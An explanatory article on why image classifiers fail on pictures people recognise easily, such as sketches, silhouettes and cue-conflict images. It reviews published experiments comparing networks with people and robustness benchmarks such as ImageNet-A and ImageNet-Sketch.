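# Why image classifiers fail to recognise pictures that people recognise easily

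## What counts as a recognition failure?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns the name of what it shows, picked from a fixed list of classes. Since 2012 the best classifiers have been neural networks, which are very accurate on ordinary photographs but go badly wrong on some other pictures, including ones that people name at a glance. In *Suddenly, a leopard print sofa appears…*, the blogger Artem Khurshudov (2015) tested CaffeNet, a freely available network of the time, on a picture of a sofa with leopard-print upholstery. CaffeNet put it in class 290, which is the jaguar in the class list on Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for ImageNet*. The same list includes "studio couch, day bed" as class 831, which would have been a good answer.

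Khurshudov then tried Clarifai, Wolfram's ImageIdentify and services from Microsoft and Google. He reported that none of them recognised the sofa, though he admitted to turning the picture on its side for part of the testing. The evidence is anecdotal, since it consists of one documented case of the sofa being labelled a jaguar and several less well documented failures. It is still useful because the picture showed a real sofa made with that fabric, and nobody had tampered with the picture to trick a computer.

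He also offered an explanation, which he called a guess. A jaguar's large rosettes contain a small black spot, a leopard's rosettes are smaller, and a cheetah has plain spots instead of rosettes. A network that must tell the three cats apart gains a lot from learning these patterns and little from learning the jaw or the paws, so it may mistake a sofa with similar spots for one of the cats.

### From pixels to an answer

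Codewords' *Neural networks are magical* goes through a single classification with GoogLeNet, a network that won several categories of the 2014 ImageNet competition. The program resizes a picture of a kitten to 224 by 224 pixels, which at three colour values per pixel makes 150,528 numbers. The network passes these numbers through many layers of arithmetic and ends with one raw score for each class, the logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to one:

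$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_k$ is the logit of class $k$, and the sum in the denominator runs over all the classes. The program gives the class with the largest $p_k$ as its answer, and that largest value is the model's confidence.

Suppose a classifier has only three classes, jaguar, sofa and teapot, and gives a picture the logits 5, 2 and 0. The exponentials are about 148.4, 7.4 and 1, which add up to 156.8. Dividing each by the total gives probabilities of about 0.95 for jaguar, 0.05 for sofa and 0.01 for teapot (these add up to slightly more than one because of rounding). A three-point lead in the logits becomes a ratio of about twenty to one in the probabilities. The probabilities depend only on the gaps between the logits, so logits of 105, 102 and 100 would give the same result.

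The three numbers must sum to one whatever the picture shows. Television static gets its share of jaguar, sofa and teapot, and so does a photograph of a bridge, because the formula leaves nothing over for "none of these". Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, give the example of a food classifier whose users upload selfies. Without some extra mechanism, each selfie becomes a dish. (Why the winning number is so often a high one is a separate problem, with its own literature.)

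The network computes its logits using weights, adjustable numbers that are set during training. Most classifiers in this field are trained on ImageNet-1k, a set of 1,281,167 photographs in 1,000 classes. Its makers collected the pictures from Flickr and other search engines and had people check them by hand (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*). Each photograph has exactly one correct label. No class contains another, so there is no "dog" class alongside "beagle". Well over a hundred of the classes are dog breeds.

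Training compares the softmax output with the label and computes a penalty, the cross-entropy loss:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_{i,\,y_i}$$

The loss is the average, over the $N$ photographs, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the labelled class $y_i$. In the example above, the penalty is 0.055 if the label was jaguar, 3.055 if it was sofa and 5.055 if it was teapot. The penalty is much larger for a confident mistake than for a hesitant one. Training works through the photographs in small batches and, after each batch, shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. This raises the labelled class's logit and lowers every other logit, including that of any second object in the photograph.

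The formula doesn't refer to shape, parts or what an object is for. Any feature that separates the classes in the training photographs will lower the loss, and nothing in the procedure favours the features that people would use. Khurshudov illustrates this with a hypothetical training set of 99 leopards and one sofa, on which a classifier that always answers "leopard" is wrong only 1% of the time. ImageNet-1k is far more balanced, since its makers aimed for roughly a thousand pictures per class. It should therefore contain plenty of studio couches, but it presumably lacks spotted ones.

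### Unfamiliar pictures

Images like the spotted sofa are usually called *out-of-distribution* (OOD), which means they are unlike the images the model trained on. The formal definition treats the training set as a sample from a joint probability distribution over images $X$ and labels $Y$. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, defines test data as OOD when they come from a different joint distribution. This can happen in two different ways.

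In *covariate shift*, the object belongs to a class the model knows but looks different from the training images. An example is a pencil drawing of a Siamese cat shown to a model trained only on photographs. In the survey's notation, $P(X)$, the distribution of images, changes, while $P(Y|X)$, which gives the correct label for each image, stays the same.

In *semantic shift*, the object belongs to none of the model's classes. ImageNet-1k has classes for zebras, gazelles and llamas but not giraffes, so even a clear, ordinary photograph of a giraffe is an example of semantic shift for a classifier limited to those thousand classes.

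*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two kinds of shift as independent, which seems right. A pencil drawing of a giraffe shows both kinds, while the leopard-print sofa shows only one, because sofas are on the class list and only the upholstery is unusual.

The boundary between semantic and covariate content depends on the list of classes. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) defines semantic content as what alone fixes an image's label, and covariate content as features such as style and lighting. The paper cites beach and snow as difficult cases, because other datasets might treat them as background but they are labels in ImageNet-21K, the larger collection behind ImageNet-1k. ImageNet-1k has similar cases, such as its class for velvet. If Khurshudov's sofa had been green velvet, "velvet" would have been a legitimate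 answer.

Covariate shift is also a broad category, which includes both a slightly blurred photograph of a cat and a solid black outline of one. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) argues for examining differences within each kind of shift, because the risks and useful remedies vary within each kind as well. A network that copes with blur may well fail on outlines, and a single figure for "performance under covariate shift" would hide this.

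Whether a picture is OOD also depends on the network's training data. The pencil drawing is unfamiliar to a network that has seen only photographs but familiar to one that has seen millions of drawings. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (Miyai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) argues that the original definition becomes hard to apply to models with very large and varied training sets. Researchers who work with such models have mostly moved to a different definition, under which an image is OOD if it matches none of the class names that the user supplies. By that definition, a cat drawing is not OOD if "cat" is on the user's list, however strange the drawing. The two definitions classify the pictures that matter most here in opposite ways, so it helps to check which one a paper uses.

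### Pictures made for people

Most of the evidence on recognition failures comes from *human-designed stimuli*. These are pictures that people make or alter so that other people still recognise the object although its usual appearance has changed. The main kinds are these:

- Drawings, from shaded sketches down to a few pen strokes, which keep some contours and drop colour and most of the surface.
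- Silhouettes, which keep only the outer boundary and fill it with a single tone.
- Cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one class with the texture of another.
- Pictures with rearranged parts, in which the pieces of an object are all present but in the wrong places.
- Figures hidden in patterns, where dots, stripes or smaller objects together form a larger thing that has no ordinary outline.

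*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018) contains the best-known cue-conflict image, a cat with the skin of an elephant. The image was made by style transfer, a technique that repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another. The picture of the leopard-print sofa is similar, but the sofa itself was manufactured with that pattern.

Adversarial perturbations are a different problem from failures on images such as silhouettes, although surveys often discuss them together. Yang and colleagues list adversarial examples under covariate shift next to changes of style, and *Out-of-Distribution Data* (2024) surveys both literatures. To make a perturbation, an attacker typically takes a photograph that a particular network classifies correctly, uses the network's weights to compute how each pixel affects the loss, and changes every pixel slightly in the direction that increases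 the loss. The changes are often too small for a person to see. A silhouette looks nothing like a photograph, and making one requires no knowledge of neural networks. Failure on a perturbed photograph shows that a network is sensitive to differences that people do not notice, whereas failure on a silhouette more naturally suggests that it depended on something that people can do without.

A human-designed stimulus is, by definition, one in which people recognise the object, and someone has to check that they do. If viewers cannot find the figure in the pattern either, a classifier's wrong answer is little evidence of a gap between people and classifiers. Scoring also needs care, because ImageNet-1k has five classes of domestic cat (tabby, tiger cat, Persian, Siamese and Egyptian) and no plain "cat". A silhouette gives little basis for choosing between a tabby and a tiger cat, so a fair test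 accepts any of the five.

### The models

Four families of model come up again and again in the experiments.

Convolutional networks, the standard design from 2012 until about 2020, slide small filters across the image. Each filter responds to a local pattern wherever it occurs, and later layers combine the responses over larger and larger areas. CaffeNet, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 are all convolutional networks, and a great many of the studies use ResNet-50.

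Vision transformers cut the image into square patches and turn each patch into a list of numbers. Each layer then updates every patch's numbers using information from all the others, so even the first layer can combine information from distant parts of the picture. Like convolutional networks, they can end in a softmax over a fixed list of classes.

Image-text matching models learn from pictures with captions. The usual example is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. One network encodes the picture, another encodes the text, and training brings the encodings of matching pairs close together. To classify a picture, the user writes a list of candidate class names and the model picks the closest one, so the user can change the list without retraining the model. The scores usually still go through a softmax over the names the user wrote.

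Language models that accept images, such as the early examples GPT-4V and LLaVA, take a picture and a question and write an answer. They do not need a list of classes, so they do not produce a single probability for each class that could be used as a measure of confidence. These models and the image-text matching models are together called vision-language models.

### Wrong answers and unjustified confidence

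CaffeNet misclassified the sofa as a jaguar. Khurshudov printed only the class number, so his post does not show how confident the network was. A wrong answer and excessive confidence are separate faults, and a classifier can have either without the other. For example, CaffeNet might have assigned the sofa a probability of 0.20 for jaguar, 0.18 for studio couch and small probabilities for everything else, which would be a wrong answer with suitably low confidence.

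The result for the elephant-skinned cat was worse. ResNet-50 gave it 63.9% for Indian elephant, 26.4% for indri (a lemur) and 9.6% for black swan, which left about 0.1% for the other 997 classes, including all five domestic cat classes. Even so, one picture is not enough to show that 63.9% was too high, because a model with accurate confidence will still be wrong on about 36 of every 100 answers at that level. Calibration is the agreement between a model's confidence and the share of its answers that are right, and measuring it takes many pictures.

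What a classifier should do depends on the kind of shift. Under covariate shift, the correct class is on the classifier's list, and Yang and colleagues observe that researchers mostly use such images to test whether a model still identifies it. A warning can also be valuable in these cases, and *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* gives the example of a system used at night, when the categories are familiar but performance is likely to drop. Under semantic shift, none of the listed classes is correct. Yang and colleagues hold that the model should then make no prediction, but classifiers that assume a closed list of classes can assign an unknown object to a known class with high confidence. Better training might one day enable a classifier to recognise the elephant-skinned cat, but a classifier limited to those thousand classes can't identify the giraffe. At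 most, it can report low confidence or decline to answer.

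## How do classifiers do on silhouettes, outlines and drawings?

Controlled experiments use dozens or hundreds of pictures, remove or change one kind of information at a time, and usually show the same pictures to people. The leopard-print sofa, by contrast, was a single picture, and nobody measured how well people name it. The earliest controlled experiments tested networks that are long out of date, but they still matter because later studies reused their designs and researchers still disagree about what the results mean.

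### Sketches

In *On the Performance of GoogLeNet and AlexNet Applied to Sketches*, Ballester and Araujo (2016) tested GoogLeNet and AlexNet on 720 sketches from nine categories (airplane, bird, car, cat, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck). AlexNet is the eight-layer convolutional network that won the 2012 ImageNet competition. Both networks had learned these objects almost entirely from photographs. The sketches, 80 per category, came from the TU-Berlin collection, a crowd-sourced set of 20,000 sketches in 250 everyday categories.

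For each sketch, they recorded a network's ten most probable labels. GoogLeNet's ten included "hook, claw" for 711 of the 720 sketches, including every airplane, bird, car, cat and truck. AlexNet's included "safety pin" for 631. Corkscrews, envelopes, necklaces, chains and nematodes (thin worms) also appeared often, whatever the sketch showed. Ballester and Araujo point out that many of these things consist of simple, thin lines, so it is understandable that a network confuses a few pen strokes with them.

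The classifiers usually ranked the correct label far down the list. For the 80 horse sketches, GoogLeNet ranked it 780th of 1,000 on average and never higher than 508th. The classifiers did best on birds, and their first answer was correct for a few bird sketches. The birds that AlexNet ranked best had slightly more realistic proportions and more feather detail than those it ranked worst, although Ballester and Araujo thought that people would easily recognise the worst ones too.

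They cite a human baseline of 73.1% accuracy, which the collection's makers measured across all 250 categories, not just these nine, so people also misidentified about one sketch in four. But bad drawing can't explain why the classifier labels nearly every sketch in nine different categories a hook.

### Silhouettes

In the same year, Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck (2016) judged very similar networks much more favourably in *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity*. They took 61 everyday objects from a later, coloured version of a set of line drawings that psychologists have used for decades, and prepared each one in colour, in greyscale and as a silhouette. CaffeNet, GoogLeNet and VGG-19 (a convolutional network with 19 layers) each gave a single best guess, which counted as correct only if it matched the object's name exactly.

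The networks got about 80–90% of the colour drawings right. Their accuracy was about 15 points lower on greyscale versions and another 30 points lower on silhouettes, at roughly 40%. Thirty people, ten for each version, saw the same pictures for a tenth of a second each and picked a name from a list of 657. They were nearly perfect on the colour drawings, slightly worse on greyscale and considerably worse on silhouettes. The networks were less accurate overall, but the order of difficulty was the same, and they were more often right on the silhouettes that people found easy.

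GoogLeNet matched people on the coloured drawings, which have filled surfaces with shading, but did very poorly on the TU-Berlin sketches, which are mostly bare lines. "Drawing" is evidently too broad a category to predict how a network will perform.

Kubilius and his co-authors then tested for sensitivity to shape with nine invented objects, which varied in their overall envelope (tall, square or wide) and their character (spiky, smooth or cube-like). People judging the objects' similarity group them by character and pay little attention to the envelope. The upper layers of the networks grouped them in much the same way, while simpler computer-vision programs mostly grouped them by raw pixel similarity. An experiment with letters from six invented fonts gave a similar result. The researchers concluded that networks trained only to classify photographs acquire an abstract sense of shape that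 resembles the human one.

This is evidence against the view that such networks ignore shape. But spikiness and smoothness are visible in any short stretch of contour. A network could sort the nine objects correctly without using how the stretches fit together, so the experiment doesn't show what kind of shape information the networks had learned.

### Forty silhouettes in the wrong texture

Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, began with what they call the latency problem. A network that relies on texture whenever it is present might still be able to use shape, with the texture masking that ability. Showing that texture can mislead a network therefore doesn't show that it can't use shape. The experimenter has to remove the texture and see whether the network then relies on shape.

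The researchers ran VGG-19 on four kinds of picture, and AlexNet on all but the first. Every object belonged to one of the thousand classes, half were animals and half were artefacts, and the researchers checked that people named them easily. The table below shows the scores for VGG-19, the better of the two networks. In the last column, a picture counts as correct if the right label was among the five most probable.

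| Picture | Number | First answer correct | Correct within top five |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Silhouette filled with another object's texture | 40 | 5 | 8 |
| Photograph of a glass figurine | 20 | 0 | 2 |
| Outline | 40 | 0 | 2 |
| Black silhouette on white | 40 | 12 | 20 |

The filled silhouettes included a teapot with the surface of a golf ball and a camel with a zebra's stripes. VGG-19 named the shape first in 5 of the 40 and the texture first in 4, so for the other 31 its answer matched neither. On average it ranked the correct shape label 209th. An airplane filled with otter fur came out as a hatchet, then a nail, then a hook. (Cue-conflict scoring, which counts only the answers that match one of the two cues, would discard most of these pictures.)

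The correct shape was among the network's top five answers for seven of the 20 artefacts but only one of the 20 animals. When Baker and his co-authors compared only the two competing labels, VGG-19 gave the shape a higher probability than the texture for 14 artefacts and three animals. They offer several explanations. One is that a sofa can have any pattern but a leopard can't, so training rewards a network for discounting texture in artefacts. Another is that an animal's outline changes with its pose.

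The glass figurines tested whether a network could recognise an object despite its material. Neither network's first answer was right for any of the 20. VGG-19 labelled a glass goose a web site and a glass polar bear a can opener. It did best on a grand piano, for which the correct label came second with 21%, behind "radio telescope" with 53%. The researchers then found five more glass pianos, and VGG-19 missed all of them, which suggests that some detail of the first photograph, rather than the shape of the piano, had helped it.

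On the outlines, VGG-19 gave "envelope" as its first or second answer for 14 of the 40 pictures and "corkscrew" for 10. Both labels are also common in Ballester and Araujo's lists, so two groups using different drawings found the same error. Baker and his co-authors suggest that people see a closed line as the edge of a solid object, whereas a network may treat the line itself as the object. Answers such as "hook" and "safety pin" fit that idea, but it doesn't explain why the correct label got more than chance probability for a few outlines of solid objects.

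Results were much better for the black silhouettes, with 20 correct in the top five. That number fell to 7 with white figures on black and to 9 with red figures on white, even though a silhouette's colour carries no information about what the object is. VGG-19 recognised a cannon in black but gave "fire engine" for the same cannon in red. When the 40 silhouettes were reduced to their outlines, only three made the top five. An outline has the same contour as its silhouette, so a network that had extracted the shape from one should have recognised the other.

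These results hardly conflict with the earlier favourable ones. The network's first answer was right for 12 of the 40 silhouettes, or 30%, a little below the roughly 40% that Kubilius and his co-authors found with different silhouettes. The two groups disagree about what a network must have learned to get about a third of silhouettes right.

### Whole shapes or pieces of contour?

One silhouette in the set showed a bear drawn mostly with straight edges. People recognised it at once. VGG-19's guesses were a warplane, a stretcher and a studio couch, and it gave the bear a probability of 0.03%, which is lower than chance. Warplanes and couches have straight edges, unlike real bears. Baker and colleagues hypothesised from such errors that the networks use local features of the contour, such as the curve of a handle or the claw of a hammer, but not how those features are arranged.

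To test this, they took six silhouettes for which VGG-19 had the correct label among its top five guesses (a camel, a hammer, a microphone, a warplane, a shirt and a violin) and altered each in two ways. In one version they cut up the figure and rearranged the parts, which destroys the overall shape but keeps most of the local contour. In the other they kept the figure whole but gave it a sawtooth edge. Ten students saw each version mixed in with ordinary silhouettes and wrote down what they saw.

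| Version | VGG-19, top five | People, one second | People, unlimited time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rearranged parts | 5 of 6 | 28% | 37% |
| Sawtooth edge | 0 of 6 | 92% | 97% |

(The paper's results section gives 23% for the first human figure, but its abstract says 28%, and so do its results for the individual objects when averaged.)

The sawtooth edge affected the network far more than rearranging the parts did. On average, the network gave the correct label 2.26 times as much probability for the unaltered figures as for the rearranged ones, while the sawtooth edge cut that probability by a factor of about 59. The network's answers for the jagged figures included poodles and curly-coated retrievers, whose only resemblance to a jagged hammer may be a ragged border.

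The paper concludes that such networks have no access to global shape, but six pictures are too few to support a claim that strong. The sawtooth edges also replaced the original local information with new information that pointed to the wrong class, which could have outweighed a weak sensitivity to global shape. The result does show that VGG-19 relied far more on pieces of contour than on their arrangement, and that people do the opposite.

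Baker and Elder (2022), in *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape*, extended the rearrangement test to a larger set of animal silhouettes. They call the altered figures Frankensteins, which Elder describes in Gadget's *Even smartest AI can’t match human eye* as objects taken apart and put back together the wrong way round. The figures confused people but not the networks. Besides the whole and Frankenstein animals, the experiment had a third condition, labelled "fragmented" in the published data (Baker, 2022, *Deep Learning Models Fail to Capture the Holistic Nature of Human Shape*).

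Baker and Elder also tested networks that other researchers had made more brain-like by changing their design or training, but these weren't sensitive to arrangement either. None of the networks could accurately predict people's judgements on individual trials. Elder guesses that naming objects is too narrow a task to make networks sensitive to the whole shape, and that they would need training on a wider range of tasks.

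Rearranged figures are awkward evidence because they have no right answer. A network that labels a scrambled camel "camel" gets credit for being insensitive to how the parts are arranged. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) avoids this by using pairs of pictures with the same local texture but differently arranged parts, so that each picture shows a different object. Its Configural Shape Score measures whether a model recognises both objects in a pair. A model that relies only on local texture can't do this, because it would give the same answer for both pictures.

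### Newer networks

Most of the networks discussed so far are convolutional and were trained on ImageNet-1k. Studies from 2025 and 2026 cover far more models, with more varied designs and training sets.

Herzog, Lonnqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Contour integration in humans and CNNs*, compared 50 people with 1,038 networks. The pictures showed objects from 12 everyday categories, such as bananas and shovels, with their contours broken into disconnected pieces. To recognise an object, a viewer has to join the pieces into longer lines, a process called contour integration. People saw heavily fragmented versions first, so they couldn't use what they had learned from easier ones. According to *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision*, which by its description reports the same experiment, people stayed highly accurate even on heavily fragmented objects, while most of the models were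 near chance (about 8%).

Researchers disagree about whether the weakness lies in the design of the networks or in their training. In the position paper *CNNs Don't See Shape*, Kayyam (2026), who works at the chip company BrainChip, argues that more data can't fix purely feed-forward convolutional networks, which pass information in one direction only, and that new architectures need to replace them. Doshi (2025) reports that standard feed-forward networks with ordinary object-recognition training did not show human-like contour integration until they were trained further on that task. So the architecture permits this one component of shape perception, even if learning to classify photographs doesn't produce it.

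The largest direct test of silhouettes appeared in the journal *iScience* in September 2026. Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues at New York University compared people with more than 200 networks of many designs and training methods. They altered 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories. Some became plain black silhouettes, and some became patches of texture, such as fur, with no recognisable contour. Others were filled with many small objects side by side, which kept the internal detail but destroyed the usual outline. The fullest press account is dpa-AFX's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen*.

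No network matched the human pattern of successes and failures across all the conditions. The networks did worse than people whenever only the overall shape was left to go by, a result that ABC Color, a Paraguayan newspaper, also describes as systematic. Neither report gives accuracy figures, so we can't tell from them whether the gap has narrowed since VGG-19.

In a follow-up experiment, the team filled the outlines of animals and objects with many small crosses. People still named them easily, but most of the networks failed. Deutschlandfunk (2026) reports that they labelled cats and butterflies as crossword puzzles, window screens or chain mail. dpa-AFX adds nematodes, a label GoogLeNet had given to sketches ten years earlier. All four labels are ImageNet-1k classes. Like the sawtooth edge, the crosses add evidence for a wrong answer as well as removing evidence for the right one, so the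 plain black silhouettes are a cleaner test. People also did better than the networks on those silhouettes, so the crosses only made an existing gap easier to see.

dpa-AFX reports that the accuracy of image-text models was clearly more human-like overall than that of conventional networks, but that they lost this advantage when the overall form was disrupted or had to be judged in isolation. This suggests that training on captions helps with ordinary pictures and some altered ones, but does little for the ability to recognise things by shape alone.

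Commercial chatbots that accept images seem to do much better. The University of Auckland's *Blindspots in AI vision revealed in study* (2026) describes clinical vision tests that Katherine Storrs and Gene Tangtartharakul gave to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The systems were excellent at recognising objects, which the university illustrates with an outline of a banana and a silhouette of a bear, the animal VGG-19 took for a warplane. They were bad at seemingly simpler tasks, such as comparing line lengths or unfamiliar shapes.

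This is compatible with the New York result, because the chatbots are different models from the classifiers and image-text models in that study, and a clinical test mostly uses pictures that any healthy person can name. A system that names a bear from its silhouette but can't tell two novel blobs apart may have learned what drawings of bears look like without learning to compare shapes in general. That distinction hardly matters for naming most silhouettes, but it matters a great deal if the silhouette shows something that people rarely draw.

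### Are the comparisons fair?

All these gaps depend on how the experimenters tested the people and scored the machines, and the studies differ on almost every choice.

The most obvious difference between people and networks is viewing time. A feed-forward network makes a single pass over the picture, while a person who looks for ten seconds can move their eyes, form a guess and check it. Kubilius and his co-authors showed each picture for a tenth of a second to limit the feedback between brain areas that follows the first sweep of activity. At that speed people had much more trouble with silhouettes than with colour drawings, so part of their advantage in other studies presumably comes from extra time. Extra time doesn't explain all of it, because the networks were still less accurate than people on silhouettes shown this briefly.

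In the rearrangement test, people named intact silhouettes correctly about 95% of the time, with or without extra time. Extra time helped with some scrambled figures. With unlimited viewing time, the share of people who named the scrambled violin rose from 40% to 80%, while the share who named the hammer fell from 10% to zero. A short exposure is the right test of whether a network resembles the first moments of human vision. Someone deciding whether to replace a human inspector with a classifier should give the inspector as long as the job allows.

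The answers allowed in a test can favour either people or networks. A person picking from 657 names has to rule out objects that the network has no label for, and Kubilius and his co-authors noticed that networks sometimes beat people for this reason. For example, a network with no label for hats can't mistake an iron for a hat. Baker's students had to write a single answer without a list, while VGG-19 got credit if the right label was among its top five. On the black silhouettes, that rule raises the network's score from 12 to 20 out of 40. Because the rule favours the network, it makes the failures on outlines and figurines more convincing and the five successes on scrambled figures less so.

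Scores also depend on which of the thousand labels count as correct. Kubilius and his co-authors required an exact match. Baker's team accepted "wine bottle" for an outline of a beer bottle and "cup" for a coffee mug, and these are the only two successes in the outline row of the table. But they counted the scrambled shirt as a miss, although "sweatshirt" was in the top five. By the standard they applied to the bottle, VGG-19 would have got all six scrambled figures right.

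Grouping labels into everyday categories creates a subtler problem. Ballester and Araujo counted any of 118 dog breeds as "dog" and any of 60 kinds of bird as "bird", but had only one label each for horses and ships. They report that both networks beat random guessing on average, and that the good results for birds and dogs suggest a benefit from more training images. But a category with more labels also has more chances to land near the top by luck. If $k$ of the 1,000 labels count as correct and the order is random, the best-placed of them has an expected place of

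$$\frac{1000+1}{k+1}$$

which is about 16th for birds and 8th for dogs. Assuming that a category's place is that of its best-placed label, the comparison comes out like this:

| Category | Labels | AlexNet, mean place | GoogLeNet, mean place | Random order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bird | 60 | 27 | 42 | 16 |
| Dog | 118 | 83 | 188 | 8 |
| Car | 5 | 133 | 183 | 167 |
| Airplane | 3 | 196 | 377 | 250 |
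| Ship | 1 | 343 | 403 | 501 |
| Cat | 5 | 387 | 276 | 167 |
| Truck | 3 | 422 | 322 | 250 |
| Frog | 3 | 711 | 603 | 250 |
| Horse | 1 | 724 | 780 | 501 |

AlexNet does better than a shuffled list in three categories and GoogLeNet in one. These don't include birds and dogs, where the networks seemed to succeed. The networks did worse than Ballester and Araujo thought, and these results give little support to the suggestion that more training images help.

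The same grouping also obscures a correct result for birds. The paper states that the correct label never appears among a category's most frequent answers, but AlexNet's list for birds includes "American egret", which was in the top ten for 21 of the 80 sketches. An egret is a bird, so it should have counted under the paper's own rule. Horse sketches may have been hard to classify because the only ordinary horse class in ImageNet-1k is "sorrel", a horse of a particular reddish-brown colour, and a pen sketch has no colour.

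Instructions matter most when the picture is odd. The students who saw the scrambled violin had to write what they were shown, and one of them mentioned pieces of a broken guitar. All of them pointed out that the scrambled figures were not real examples of the objects. They had seen the parts but declined to call the result a violin, which is arguably the better answer and one that VGG-19 could not give. The human score of 28% therefore includes both failures to recognise the parts and refusals to call the scrambled whole by the object's name. A different instruction, such as "Which object did these pieces come from?", might well have raised it.

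It is hard to match people and networks on experience, because people come to the laboratory after years of cartoons, road signs and picture books, while most of the networks had seen almost nothing but photographs. Ballester and Araujo suggest that people may also have to learn to read sketches. A convolutional network can evidently learn to name sketches if it trains on them. Ballester and Araujo cite one that other researchers had trained on the TU-Berlin sketches, which reached 74.9% accuracy, slightly above the human 73.1%, partly by using the order in which people had drawn the strokes.

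Unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain these errors, however. VGG-19's training photographs included neither scrambled silhouettes nor sawtooth silhouettes, yet it did reasonably well on the scrambled ones and failed on the sawtooth ones.

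## What do robustness benchmarks show about current models?

The experiments on sketches and silhouettes mostly used small sets of pictures that each team had prepared for itself, so their scores are hard to compare across studies. Robustness benchmarks are larger, fixed test sets on which anyone can run a new model. Most use classes from ImageNet-1k, so researchers can test a standard classifier without retraining it and compare its accuracy on the unusual pictures with its accuracy on ordinary photographs. Six of these benchmarks appear in studies most often.

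| Benchmark | What changes | What stays the same |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet-C | Software adds noise, blur, weather effects or digital damage, at five strengths | The photographs and labels of an ImageNet test set |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Black-and-white sketches replace the photographs | All 1,000 classes |
| ImageNet-R | Paintings, sculptures and other renditions replace the photographs | 200 of the classes |
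| ImageNet-A | The scenes are unusually difficult | Unaltered photographs of 200 of the classes |
| ImageNet-O | The objects belong to no ImageNet-1k class | Unaltered photographs, collected in the same way as ImageNet |
| ObjectNet | The photographers varied viewpoint and background | Photographs of real objects |

ImageNet-O is the only one of the six that tests semantic shift. ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R matter most for drawings, since the others consist of photographs. ImageNet-C inherits ImageNet's labels, including the errors. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) points out that such datasets depart from ImageNet by design. These datasets may be much less unusual for a model trained on pictures from all over the web.

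### Photographs chosen because a network failed

In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) built ImageNet-A from unaltered photographs that ResNet-50 misclassified. They downloaded photographs labelled by users of iNaturalist, Flickr and other sites, and ran two versions of ResNet-50 on ten crops of each. They discarded any photograph that produced a correct answer on even one crop, or more than 15% confidence in the correct class. They then limited how often the same confusion between classes could appear and picked clear pictures by hand. For dragonflies, 81,413 photographs shrank to 8,925 after the first filter, 1,452 after the second and 80 at the end.

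The filtering affects how the scores should be interpreted. A ResNet-50 used in the filtering scores close to zero by construction, so the fairer launch result is the 2.17% scored by a ResNet-50 that the team trained afresh. Ordinary classifiers score about 90% or more on the usual ImageNet photographs of the same 200 classes, and the team estimated that their own graduate students scored about 90% on ImageNet-A. But because the first filter removed 89% of the dragonfly photographs, a score of 2% on what remained is weak evidence of how often the network would fail on dragonflies in a garden.

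ImageNet-A shows that different networks share weaknesses. Its pictures were chosen because ResNet-50 misclassified them, but networks of quite different design also did poorly on them. DeiT-base, a vision transformer, classified only 28.2% of them correctly. After looking at tens of thousands of candidate pictures, Hendrycks and colleagues thought many errors came from the objects' surroundings. Networks associated hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds, wood with nails and snow with shovels. Pictures of one swimming alligator were classified as a cliff, a lynx and a fox squirrel.

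ImageNet-O needs a different measure, because none of the classifier's answers can be right. The test mixes 2,000 unfamiliar photographs with 10,000 familiar ones and ranks them by the network's confidence. The unfamiliar ones should rank lowest. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) measures how well the ranking separates the two groups. A perfect ranking gets 100%, and a random one gets 16.67%, the share of unfamiliar photographs in the mixture. ResNet-50 got 16.2%, slightly worse than random. Here too the team had picked photographs to which a ResNet-50 gave high confidence, so the result shows that such photographs exist but not how common they are.

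### How much does zooming help?

*ImageNet-Hard* (Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) tested six networks on ImageNet and four of these benchmarks. The researchers first gave each network the standard central crop of every picture. They then resized each picture to 36 scales and cut nine crops at each scale, making 324 versions, and counted the network as correct on that picture if it got any version right.

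A program with 324 guesses could name the right class every time by listing all 200, so the results for the 36 most useful crops are more informative. The table gives these results for ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet-1k, and for a large CLIP model, trained on images and captions from the web.

| Benchmark | Chance with 36 guesses | ResNet-50, one crop | ResNet-50, best of 36 | CLIP, one crop | CLIP, best of 36 |
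| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet | 3.6% | 75.8% | 94.5% | 75.0% | 94.2% |
| ImageNet-A | 18.0% | 0.2% | 55.7% | 71.3% | 97.2% |
| ImageNet-R | 18.0% | 35.4% | 61.4% | 87.7% | 98.6% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 3.6% | 22.9% | 41.7% | 58.2% | 83.8% |
| ObjectNet | 31.9% | 36.2% | 69.6% | 66.3% | 89.6% |

With a single crop, the two models are within a point of each other on ordinary photographs. CLIP is 35 points ahead on sketches and 52 points ahead on renditions. So ImageNet accuracy is a poor predictor of accuracy on drawings, at least when the models were trained on such different pictures.

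The extra crops correct a large share of the errors, but the proportion varies by dataset. They correct about 77% of ResNet-50's errors on ordinary ImageNet photographs but only 24% of its errors on sketches, although the chance rate is the same for both. They correct 56% on ImageNet-A and 40% on ImageNet-R, again with equal chance rates. Many failures on photographs seem to come from the framing, because the object is too small in the picture or something else in it interferes with recognition. Sketches usually have no background to interfere, and ResNet-50 still gets most of them wrong whichever crop is used.

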